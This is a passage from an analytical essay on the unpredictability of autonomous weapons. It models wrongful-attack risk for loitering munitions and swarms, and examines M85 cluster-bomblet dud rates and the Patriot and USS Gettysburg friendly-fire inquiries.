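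A longer flight makes the commander's information less useful. A car travelling at 30 km/h crosses a square 10 km wide in 20 minutes. Even a full count of the vehicles in the square just before launch would be of little use in predicting which ones would be there at the end of a two-hour flight. Light and weather may also have changed by then.

A larger area contains more objects and usually more kinds of terrain. It also takes longer to reconnoitre, so the commander is less likely to have recent information about all of it. Limits on area and duration are therefore an obvious form of control.

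Unlike these factors, the enemy has a reason to be hard to anticipate. Bode and Watts trace the general point to the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz, who held that commanders could not know how, where or when an adversary would choose to fight. When a weapon is autonomous, some of this uncertainty about the enemy becomes uncertainty about what the weapon will do. For example, air-defence crews switch off their radars to avoid detection. A waiting anti-radar munition attacks when a radar comes back on, so the enemy crew unintentionally determines when the strike happens. Enemies can also try to avoid being recognised. Kayser and Pletsch mention a test in which marines evaded a recognition system by hiding in boxes or doing somersaults, which requires none of the computation used to craft inputs that deceive a classifier.

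### How many civilian vehicles does a search meet?

The number of civilian vehicles a weapon encounters depends on the area it searches, how long it searches and how much traffic there is. If the hypothetical loitering munition searches 100 km² for armoured vehicles, and there are 0.2 civilian vehicles per km², a single quick sweep encounters an average of 0.2 × 100 = 20 civilian vehicles. The software therefore has to correctly classify a vehicle as not a target about 20 times.

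The number of civilian vehicles the weapon meets will vary from sweep to sweep. If the vehicles' positions are independent of one another, the number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Here the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the weapon would meet between 12 and 29 civilian vehicles on roughly 95% of sweeps.

A munition that stays over the area also meets vehicles that arrive during its flight. If its sensors detect all of them, the average number is

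m = dA + ft

where d is the density of civilian vehicles at the start, A is the area, f is the number of new arrivals per hour and t is the time in hours. With ten arrivals an hour, a two-hour search of the same area meets 20 + 20 = 40 civilian vehicles on average.

| Search | Average number met | Range in about 95% of searches |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km², one quick sweep | 20 | 12 to 29 |
| 25 km², one quick sweep | 5 | 1 to 10 |
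| 100 km², two hours | 40 | 28 to 53 |
| 25 km², two hours | 15 | 8 to 23 |
| 100 km², two hours, twice the traffic | 80 | 63 to 98 |

Shrinking the search area from a square of 100 km² to one of 25 km² cuts the average for a quick sweep to a quarter, but the average for a two-hour search falls only from 40 to 15 because new vehicles arrive across the boundary. The smaller square has half the perimeter, so about five vehicles an hour enter it instead of ten. On longer flights, these arrivals matter more, and shrinking the area alone reduces the average by a smaller proportion.

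The range grows with the average, but more slowly. The standard deviation is 45% of the average when the average is 5, 22% when it is 20 and 11% when it is 80. A commander can therefore estimate the total with a smaller percentage error for a large search than for a small one. This does little to help predict the munition's actions, because a larger search also includes more vehicles that it might attack.

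Real traffic is less evenly spread than the calculation assumes. If vehicles travel in convoys of five, a quick sweep of 100 km² still encounters 20 vehicles on average, but in only about four convoys. The standard deviation rises from 4.5 to 10 vehicles, and the 95% range widens to between 5 and 40. A commander who knew the average traffic exactly could still misjudge the number encountered on a given day by a factor of two or more.

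The weapon attacks a civilian vehicle only if its software mistakes the vehicle for a target. Suppose the software has a 1% chance of mistaking each civilian vehicle for an armoured one, independently of the others, and the weapon finds no real target that would end its search early. The chance of at least one false match is then about 18% if the weapon encounters an average of 20 civilian vehicles, 33% for 40 and 55% for 80. The software is equally accurate in all three cases, but the risk rises because the weapon encounters more vehicles.

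### When machines respond to one another

The behavior of several autonomous systems in the same place is harder to anticipate than that of one, because each system becomes part of the others' surroundings. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions between systems, or among the components of a single system, can create feedback loops, and that these may be more likely when the systems use machine learning. The number of pairs that could interact also rises quickly, from one pair with two systems to 190 with 20.

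A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate their actions. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for UNIDIR, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) explain that directly controlling each robot is impossible and would defeat the purpose of a swarm. People instead give orders to the swarm as a whole, and algorithms divide up the work. Depending on the swarm, the robots may follow a leader robot, vote, or bid for tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how the rules each robot follows relate to the group's behaviour.

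*Self-organized aggregation without computation*, a 2014 paper by Melvin Gauci and colleagues, shows how indirect that relationship can be. Each robot in the experiment had no memory and one sensor, which detected only whether another robot was directly in its line of sight. A robot turned on the spot if it detected another, and otherwise drove backwards in a circle. The robots had no instruction to gather, yet in 30 trials with 40 real robots, 98.6% of them ended up in one cluster. The researchers wanted the robots to gather, but they found the rule by systematically searching the possible rules in simulation, not by deducing it from that goal.

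The result also shows that a group can be more predictable than its members. Someone who had watched a few trials could confidently predict that a cluster would form, but not the path of any one robot or which few would be left out. Predicting the group's behavior may be enough for robots that map a building. With armed robots, people would also need to know what each robot will do, because a single robot can kill someone.

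Designers often discover such behaviour by trial and error. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) describes researchers who find group behaviours by experimenting with rules in simulation and then have great difficulty reproducing them with physical robots. Designers can instead choose the desired behaviour first and then design rules to produce it. *Agent-Based Emulation for Deploying Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2024) takes another approach, using a rough simulation only to decide which physical experiments are worth running. Both approaches help designers produce a desired behaviour, but neither can rule out all unwanted ones.

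Swarms may also change their behaviour abruptly. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Stochastic Mechanism Underlying Collective Behavior*, studied wood ants and built robot swarms on the same statistical principle. The swarms imitated the phases of matter, although each robot did very little computation. The researchers aimed to make cooperation easier to scale up, but the comparison with matter suggests that a swarm might also switch suddenly from one pattern to another when, say, its members become more crowded. Water likewise freezes at a threshold while its molecules go on obeying the same laws.

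In a hypothetical military case, 20 munitions are each programmed to follow any neighbour that dives at a target, so that each tank is hit several times. Each munition has a 0.5% chance per mission of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank, so there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the 20 will do so. Without the rule, such an error would usually send one munition at the vehicle, but with it, the neighbours follow, then their own neighbours, and all 20 may attack. Nobody wrote an instruction for the whole group to attack one vehicle, and testing the munitions one at a time would never reveal this behaviour.

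### Three weapons compared

Ships' close-in guns, anti-radar munitions and drones that recognise vehicles by camera can all attack without further human intervention, but the users of each are uncertain about different things.

| | Close-in gun | Anti-radar munition | Camera-guided drone in autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Phalanx, Goalkeeper | Harpy | Kargu-2, as advertised |
| What triggers an attack | An incoming projectile | A radar signal | An image that the software classifies as a target |
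| Where it attacks | Near the ship | Wherever a matching radar transmits in the search area | Wherever it finds a match in the search area |
| What the user does not know at activation | The exact moment and direction of fire | Which radar it will attack, where and when | Which object it will attack, where and when, and possibly what counts as a match |

Guns such as the Phalanx and Goalkeeper resemble the stationary missile defences that the ICRC thought might be predictable enough. According to Kayser and Pletsch, another reason these guns have caused less concern than newer weapons is that the user is beside the gun and can switch it off after noticing a change in the surroundings. Although a gun on a warship is not stationary, its user moves with it. The resemblance is weaker when friendly aircraft are nearby, because the gun's surroundings are then more cluttered, even though its mechanism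 is the same.

The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the 1980s and early 1990s, has a narrow target profile but can act over a wide area. According to Bode and Watts, munitions of its generation were meant for targets that the user knew were present but whose exact position might have changed. They also say it is unclear whether any force has used the Harpy in an autonomous mode, although analysts often call it an autonomous weapon and cite it more than any other example. The Harpy is therefore better evidence that such weapons can be built than that armies use them.

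A camera-guided drone can search just as widely, and its target profile is harder to understand if the software learned it from images. STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2, has advertised the drone's image processing and machine learning for attacks on fixed and moving targets, and has described testing it in swarms of up to 20. These manufacturer's claims do not show how soldiers have used the drone.

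### On the battlefield

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions that at least 16 states had acquired by 2023. Manufacturers advertised most of them as requiring an operator to authorise each strike. The catalogue contains references to AI for only two, the Kargu-2 and Russia's Lancet-3. After studying the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, Bode and Watts concluded that sensor-based targeting appeared to have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom some munitions use force. This conclusion is tentative because armies and manufacturers disclose little about how operators control these weapons. Kayser and Pletsch add that removing the requirement for human approval would be technically easy, so a change of settings could make the same drone much less predictable.

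Reports from Ukraine in 2025 describe several degrees of autonomy. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March that Ukrainian forces were automating particular functions but had not reached full autonomy. One such function is the final approach to a target, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. If a person has already chosen the target, there is little doubt about what the drone will try to hit.

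Swarms were not yet operational when Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were using small groups of drones, typically three, that coordinated with one another to determine when to strike a Russian position. A group of three has only three pairs that can interact, and the operators had already chosen the position, so these attacks were far more constrained than a search by a large swarm would be.

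The closest match to the hypothetical loitering munition is the V2U, a Russian attack drone. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone could use AI to search for and select targets by itself. This claim comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and it does not establish how often a V2U has attacked something that no person had chosen.

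## When do the effects of an attack become unpredictable?

Even a complete list of the targets that a drone such as the V2U had selected would not show how much harm its attacks did. Uncertainty about that harm is outcome unpredictability, which Holland Michel attributes to technical and operational unpredictability together, but neither determines it alone.

The crew of a ship's close-in gun cannot foresee when or in which direction it will fire, but over empty sea its effects are narrowly limited because the incoming missile is almost the only thing it can hit. Kayser and Pletsch observe that the users of such defences know roughly where the force will fall, which makes the effects easier to judge.

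An attack can also have unpredictable effects when the weapon itself is predictable. A crew may bomb a bridge at coordinates they chose themselves, and the bomb may work exactly as it did in trials, but they still may not know who is crossing at that moment or that the bridge carries a hospital's water main. Strictly speaking, this attack involves neither technical nor operational unpredictability. Holland Michel's definition does not cover everything that makes an outcome hard to foresee, because it describes only what the weapon adds to commanders' existing uncertainty about the place they are attacking.

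### Combining the two kinds

For the hypothetical loitering munition, a short calculation combines the two. Let q be the chance that the software mistakes a given civilian vehicle for an armoured one, which is a technical matter, and let n be the number of civilian vehicles it meets, which is an operational one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

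| | 5 vehicles met | 20 vehicles met |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error rate | 5% | 18% |
| 5% error rate | 23% | 64% |

The error rate might be 1% in trials and 5% in an unfamiliar landscape. A commander needs both the error rate and the number of vehicles to calculate a single figure, and one who knows neither exactly faces a chance of between 5% and 64%. If reconnaissance established that there were 20 vehicles, the range would narrow to 18% to 64%. If better testing established an error rate of 1% instead, the range would be 5% to 18%.

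The formula assumes, among other things, that the munition finds no real target before it has assessed every civilian vehicle. Suppose instead that there is one tank in the area, that the software always recognises it, and that the munition is equally likely to meet it at any point in the sequence. With 20 civilian vehicles and a 1% error rate, the chance of a wrongful attack falls from 18% to about 9%, because the munition often finds the tank first.

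The formula also assumes that the software assesses each vehicle only once. A munition that circles for two hours may assess the same vehicle many times. Five independent assessments of each of the 20 vehicles would raise the chance of a wrongful attack to 63%. But repeated assessments of the same vehicle from similar angles tend to produce the same result, so the true figure would probably lie between 18% and 63%.

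The most doubtful assumption is that errors on different vehicles are independent. Suppose all 20 vehicles are vans of the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the software mistakes every van of that model for an armoured vehicle and a 99% chance that it mistakes none. Each van still has a 1% chance of being misclassified, but the chance of a wrongful attack is now only 1%. This is an improvement for a single munition, which can attack only once, but it is much more dangerous for a large number of munitions.

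Even a correct value of P is only the chance of a wrongful attack. The harm would depend on the vehicle, which might be an empty van in a field or a bus with 40 passengers.

### How long an error can continue

The harm also depends on how much damage a weapon can do before someone stops it. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this its damage potential. It grows with the power of the warhead, the amount of ammunition, the speed of the attacks, the area the weapon can reach and the time between the first error and a person's correction.

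To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares four weapons that could all use the same radar seeker and asks what would happen if the seeker mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The first is the HARM, an American missile that flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has already located. It has little time or space to find a wrong target, and the operator can stop firing after one bad strike. The second is the Harpy, which can search for more than two and a half hours, so the same fault is more likely to lead it to a wrong target, although it can still destroy only one. The operator can stop launching them but may be unable to recall those already in the air.

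The other two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. If a person has to approve each target, the damage from a faulty seeker may end with a single missile. Without that approval, the drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles. All four weapons would have the same technical fault, but the worst case ranges from one wrongful strike to one for every missile the drone carries.

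In the comparison, human approval is a way to stop errors, but it works only if the operator has enough information to notice them. Scharre accepts this and warns against approval that is merely a formality. He also accepts that a person may not notice a failure until the first strike has gone wrong. Human approval therefore limits the number of errors more reliably than it prevents the first one.

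### A hundred munitions with one flaw

If an army launches 100 munitions and each has a 1% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, the average is one wrongful attack. That average is the same whether or not the errors are independent, but the chance of having no wrongful attacks, or many, depends on whether the errors tend to occur together.

A common-mode failure has one cause and affects many copies of a system at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the software in 100 munitions contains a flaw that this battlefield will trigger. If it does, all 100 err, and otherwise none do, so the average number of errors is still one.

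| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrongful attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance of 100 | practically zero | 1% |

Ten or more wrongful attacks are over 100,000 times as likely with the shared flaw. A commander who compared only the two fleets' average harm would miss this. So would one who relied on experience, because in 99 operations out of 100 the fleet with the flaw would make no mistakes, while the other would usually make one or two in each.

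Errors that are only partly shared can still make a large number of wrongful attacks much more likely. If a shared flaw causes only a tenth of the average number of wrongful attacks and the other errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about 0.1%, which is more than 10,000 times the chance if all errors were independent.

Copies of the same software are likely to share flaws because they contain the same code and weights. A hacker who finds a way into one munition has probably found a way into every other munition running that software. Scharre contrasts this with soldiers, and thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them across a battlefield would make precisely the same mistake. This is true of errors of perception, but less so of errors that come from higher up the chain of command, since a whole brigade can act on one wrong map or one unlawful order. Still, a soldier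 with a wrong map may notice the school in front of him, and the more soldiers there are, the more likely it is that one of them will notice.

Scharre also describes a real case in which eight American F-22 fighters were flying to their first deployment in the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computer systems shut down. His source is a retired general's account on television, not an engineering report. Everyone knew that the date line existed, but nobody had identified its effect on the software in testing. Having eight aircraft gave no protection, because crossing the line affected them all in the same way.

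Engineers often add a backup component in case the first fails, but it may not help if both fail for the same reason. If two recognition programs each have a 1% chance of accepting a civilian vehicle as a target, and their errors are independent, both will accept it about once in 10,000 times. If they were trained on the same photographs, they may make the same mistakes, and the chance that both accept it could be close to 1%. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) says that backups can also encourage operators to take risks.

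An army can limit the damage by launching munitions in groups. If it launches 100 munitions ten at a time and checks what each group hit before sending the next, a flaw that makes every munition err should cause ten wrongful attacks instead of 100. Someone must be able to inspect the results, and the army gives up the advantage of attacking with all 100 at once. Buying half of the munitions from a second manufacturer might halve the worst case, if the two programs do not have the same weakness.

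### Are other weapons any more certain?

A sceptic might argue that unpredictability is no special reason to worry about autonomous weapons, because no weapon has fully foreseeable effects. Artillery shells fired from the same gun with the same settings land in different places, and armies have used artillery for centuries.

Artillery shells fired with the same aim land in different places, but gunners can measure this scatter. They express it as a probable error, the distance from the average point of impact within which half of the shells fall. Suppose the probable error is 30 m along the line of fire and a clinic stands 120 m beyond the target. If the scatter follows a bell curve, about one shell in 290 will land at least that far beyond the target. Aiming 30 m shorter would reduce this to about one in 2,700. The crew cannot predict where the next shell will land, but they can estimate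 how likely it is to land that far and adjust their aim to make this less likely.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction in advising commanders on AI systems that support decisions. The next toss of a fair coin is irreducibly uncertain, although anyone can learn the odds. The paper treats a prediction of where a ballistic missile will land as more trustworthy than a prediction of what an enemy will do, because the missile prediction rests on well-understood physical laws.

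Whether people can reduce an uncertainty is a separate question from whether they have measured it. More tosses of a coin will never reveal the next result, but anyone can calculate fair odds for a bet on it. Testers could reduce the uncertainty about the munition's error rate in an unfamiliar landscape by running trials there, but until they do, nobody has a sound figure. A commander who averaged 18% and 64% and put the risk at 41% would be treating the two error rates as equally likely without any evidence that they are.

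The reply to the sceptic is that a commander can plan for a spread of outcomes only if that spread is known. This is persuasive for artillery scatter, but less so as a general contrast between ordinary and autonomous weapons, because armies have also badly misjudged the failure rates of simple mechanical weapons.

### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter many small bomblets. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, remain dangerous for years. Israel Military Industries developed the M85 bomblet to address the high failure rates of earlier American bomblets. Each M85 weighs about 300 g, and one 155 mm shell holds 49 of them. The M85 has no computer and does not select targets, but it has a self-destruct device intended to detonate it if the main fuse fails.

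Most published references put the failure rate of the M85 submunition below 1%. When British forces fired more than 100,000 M85s in southern Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail. Some sources gave a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which excludes duds whose fuses have not armed. King, Dullum and Østern (2007) reject this distinction between armed and unarmed duds in *M85*. When Norwegian researchers put unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling, 19% of them exploded.

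In 2006 Norway ran one of the most thorough tests of any cluster munition. Of 9,408 M85 bomblets, 104 failed to explode, or 1.11%. The failure rate was 0.92% with the weaker of two propellant charges and 1.47% with the stronger, which makes the shell spin faster and puts more stress on the bomblets. The sample was large enough that chance alone would be unlikely to move the overall failure rate outside a range of about 0.9% to 1.3%.

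Israel fired M85 bomblets into southern Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah in the summer of 2006. King and colleagues examined sites where the bomblets had landed and found enough evidence at three of them to calculate a failure rate. The rate was at least 9.6% at one site, 11.5% at another and 12.2% at the third.

| Source | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Most published references | less than 1% |
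| British assumption, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% |
| British stock, tested in Norway, 2005 | 2.3% |
| Norwegian stock, tested in Norway, 2006 | 1.11% |
| Three strike sites, Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% |

Three sites cannot establish an average for the whole war. King and colleagues identified 19 M85 sites and studied six in detail. They learned of sites only where someone had reported unexploded bomblets, so their sample would miss any strike that left no duds. A clearance organisation's quick visit to another site suggested a dud rate of only 1.5% to 3%, but the organisation expected a full search to find more duds. Israel had not released figures on where it fired and how much. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, also clears unexploded bomblets and opposes the weapon.

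The study's figures are also conservative for other reasons. King and colleagues left out shells that had failed to open properly, and including them would have raised the rates. The ground in Lebanon was also mostly hard, which helps an impact fuse to work. At one of the sites without a firm figure, about 20 duds lay in a square of 50 by 50 m. A failure rate of 1% would mean that about 40 shells had hit that area, but there was no sign of that many. There is strong evidence that failure rates in combat were often several times those in tests, even if the true average was not 10%.

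The Norwegian trials show how a large test can miss this. The bomblets fell on a flat range of hard sand and gravel, so the main fuse nearly always worked and the self-destruct device was needed for only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets. It worked for 26 of them. The range could not reproduce soft ground, dense vegetation, years of storage or a tired gun crew. Testers also stopped work for a day because wind noise interfered with the microphones that recorded the explosions.

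Testers had measured the M85's failure rate, but in conditions unlike those in which armies used the weapon. Its technical unpredictability was therefore much greater than the tests suggested, although it involved no machine learning. The sceptic is right that unmeasured uncertainty is not peculiar to autonomous weapons, but such uncertainty can still do harm, and the Lebanese villagers who found duds in their olive groves suffered because of the mistake.

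The mistake is still easier to correct for the M85 than for a munition with a learned classifier. King and colleagues examined the duds and found fuses crimped when the shell ejected them, parts damaged by spin, and signs of collision with other bomblets. The next M85 in the same army's stores has the same mechanism, so a dud rate from Lebanon helps predict results with similar guns and ground. A munition with a learned classifier usually destroys itself, leaves no visible cause of error, and may have different software by the next war.

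The M85 also shows that a low failure rate does not guarantee limited harm. Israeli media reports suggested that Israel had fired about four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon. If only 1% had failed, roughly 40,000 duds would have remained. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) uses this point against the argument that all weapons leave duds. It compares 500 single-warhead missiles with 500 that each carry 950 bomblets. At a hypothetical failure rate of 10%, the first group would leave 50 duds and the second 47,500.

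When states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions in 2008, some wanted to exempt bomblets that had self-destruct devices or whose failure rate was below a set limit, such as 1%. According to Norwegian People's Aid, the M85 study informed the talks, and the resulting treaty did not exempt bomblets merely because they had self-destruct devices. The organisation republished the study in September 2025, after Lithuania withdrew from the treaty and while other European states were considering withdrawal.

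### Effects beyond the target

An attack can change what the enemy does next, as well as harm the people near it. Scharre describes an autonomous drone on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting has begun. The drone correctly identifies an enemy radar as the type of target it was built to attack, and destroys it without hurting any civilians. Its commanders had not decided to start a war, but the other side has no reason to believe that.

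If the enemy also has autonomous weapons, they may respond to an attack without waiting for a human decision. UNIDIR reports that some experts compare this danger to flash crashes, in which trading programs respond to one another so quickly that prices collapse before people understand why. The comparison helps explain the mechanism, but fighting would be harder to stop and reverse. A stock exchange can halt all trading and cancel some of the trades, while two armies have no common authority that can switch off both sides' weapons, and the destruction cannot be undone.

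A simple model shows how escalation could happen without any malfunction. Suppose that each side's system answers an attack with a fixed multiple of the strikes it just received, that each reply takes ten seconds, and that people need five minutes to understand the situation and intervene. The systems would exchange 30 replies in that time. If each reply is 10% smaller than the last, a single opening strike leads to about ten strikes in total and the exchange dies away. If each reply is 10% larger, the total is about 180 strikes and still rising when people intervene.

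The two sides' systems may respond with different multiples of the strikes they receive, and the exchange grows if the product of those multiples is greater than 1. If one side's system launches 0.8 times the strikes it receives and the other's launches 1.3 times, the product is 1.04 and the exchange slowly grows. The first system would then take part in an escalation even though it always responds with fewer strikes than it receives. Its engineers could not discover this in their own trials, because they do not have the enemy's software. The enemy has good reason to keep that software secret, since predictable behaviour is easier to counter.

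Real exchanges would not follow such fixed multiples. Weapons run out, some replies miss, and a government may choose not to answer an attack. The model shows only that the outcome can depend on a relationship between two systems that neither owner can test.

Evidence about how likely inadvertent escalation is comes mainly from games and simulations. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a campaign page, cites a wargame by RAND, an American research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The result shows that informed players can escalate inadvertently, but one wargame is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, and its designers chose how fast the simulated weapons reacted.

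More recently, researchers have replaced the players with language models, which makes it easier to repeat a simulated crisis many times. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examined frontier models in simulated nuclear crises and concluded that they showed sophisticated reasoning. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) evaluates how such models tend to respond in scenarios about escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons, efforts to prevent it, and arms control. Two players capable of sophisticated reasoning may be harder to predict than two that follow fixed rules, because each can work out what the other expects and exploit that expectation.

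In these simulations, a language model makes the choices that governments would make. They suggest what might happen if officials relied on such a model for advice, but they are only indirect evidence about a munition with a small image classifier. They may also be a poor guide to how humans act in a crisis, since Max Lamparth and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models and human experts behave differently in wargames. As with weapons trials, a small number of runs provides little evidence about rare events. Probasco and colleagues also note that researchers have adequately validated few tactical or operational models of war that are not based on physics.

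## Can the three kinds be told apart in real failures?

Official inquiries into accidents provide firmer evidence than simulations. The best-documented accidents involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its computer tracks objects by radar and classifies them using programmed criteria. The Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon system.

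### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight British time on 22 March 2003, a Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Before take-off, the ground crew had confirmed that the jet's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which automatically answers coded radio challenges, worked. It later stopped answering, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit warning did not show.

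As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path and radio silence matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew, who were watching for ballistic missiles, saw the symbol for an anti-radar missile coming straight at them. They challenged it and got no answer. Their equipment could send an encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler challenge that all coalition aircraft used. They had about a minute to decide, and they had learned in training to fire early and trust the system. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

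A US investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's IFF. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". The British board found eight contributory factors, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Contributory factors |
|---|---|
| Misclassification | Very broad criteria for anti-radar missiles; missing IFF codes in the battery; faulty IFF on the Tornado |
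| Circumstances of deployment | A battery without direct links to its headquarters; flight routes that ignored the Patriots' positions |
| Rules and training | Weak rules of engagement; firing doctrine and crew training; misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF |

The groups overlap a little, since the battery's isolation may also explain why it lacked the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

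The misclassification involved less technical unpredictability than one might expect. The Patriot's computer applied its criteria as written. Its programmers had made them broad enough to cover anti-radar missiles from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. An engineer who read the criteria before the war could have worked out that a descending jet with no working IFF might match them. The IFF system's unreliability was also predictable from training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the encrypted version performed very poorly in Iraq and that this was "not exactly a surprise" after many exercises.

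Nobody could have foreseen that this particular Tornado would lose its IFF and then descend towards this battery. That is operational unpredictability in the broad sense, which covers the circumstances a weapon meets. The Defense Science Board said that heavy missile attacks would have justified the Patriot's largely automatic procedures, but the Patriots faced very different circumstances. In 30 days, they engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

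The Patriots mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but those shootdowns were 18% of their 11 engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, mistaken shootdowns would have been 0.2% of engagements. The same software can therefore look excellent or unacceptable depending on how many friendly aircraft and enemy missiles there are.

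### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders put the Patriot launchers on standby so that targets could be checked again before each launch. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next accident. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

On 2 April, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference from radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only that they should prepare to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. According to Scharre, investigators still do not know why the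 missile hit the jet, although its seeker may have locked on to the jet because it was nearby.

US Central Command gave a different account, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of failures involving automated systems. It said that a battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the air-defence headquarters then made the same mistake. In another report in the database, a television reporter who was with a different Patriot battery described spurious missiles on its screens, but this doesn't establish what happened on 2 April. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents.

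If Hawley's account is right, the accident involved all three kinds of unpredictability. The false track was a technical failure, which Scharre says may have occurred because the forces had arranged their radars in an unusual way. The tactical director did not anticipate the automatic launch. The outcome was also unexpected, because a missile fired at a non-existent target would normally hit nothing.

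The launch fits the definition of operational unpredictability only loosely. It depended on a track that nobody had expected, but the tactical director was surprised mainly because he did not know, or had forgotten, which mode the batteries were in. The rule was simple and fixed. This was more a failure of understandability, and a clear display of the mode might have prevented it even if nobody could have predicted the false track.

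If Central Command's account is right, the main problem was the misclassification of a real aircraft, and the missile hit what the crew had aimed at. Engineers would then need to improve how the Patriot distinguishes aircraft from missiles. Under Hawley's account, they would also need to prevent interference between radars.

### Human error and malfunction

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and reflected hindsight bias, since the crews in both accidents had followed their training. Blaming human error would also have left the automatic mode unchanged. Engineers had adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else it could hit. The Patriot works in lower and much busier airspace. When the Army introduced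 it in 1984, it advised units not to use the automatic mode, but they came to rely on that mode after firing at Iraqi missiles in 1991.

"Malfunction" is also misleading because it suggests a broken part. UNIDIR uses a Pentagon definition of failure that includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". The Patriot that destroyed the Tornado meets this definition even though it had no broken part, because it performed as designed but not as intended.

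Separating the causes allows more specific remedies. Narrower criteria and working IFF would reduce misclassification. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and better data sharing between air-defence systems, which would change the conditions a Patriot operates in. Standby was a poor remedy because it delayed launches without addressing either problem and made an order to get ready have the same effect as an order to fire.

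The three kinds do not cover every cause of failure. Three of the eight factors in the Tornado inquiry concern rules of engagement, training and instructions. These help explain why people acted on a mistaken classification, but they are not kinds of unpredictability in the weapon.

### A warship fires on its own jets

In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea. One missile hit one jet, whose crew ejected, and the other missed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable. The captain had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it.

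The ship's strike group had spent several hours defending itself against drones and cruise missiles launched by the Houthi movement in Yemen. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, someone elsewhere in the group saw that an object identified as a cruise missile was also marked as friendly. Soon after, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

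This accident differs from the Patriot shootdowns because the published findings mostly concern what people believed and failed to tell one another, rather than weapon behavior they failed to anticipate. The outcome was unexpected because the crew were wrong about what they were shooting at. "Human error" therefore describes this accident better than it does the Patriot shootdowns, although the failures extended beyond one person. Equipment may also have contributed, since The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* mentions that the attacks strained it. Better training and communication would do more to prevent such an accident than a more predictable missile.

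Investigators need time to tell the three kinds apart. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced on 2 March that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets during Iranian attacks. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM could report that outcome within a day, but it was still investigating the cause, so nobody could yet tell which kinds of unpredictability were involved.

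### Disguise, learning and swarms

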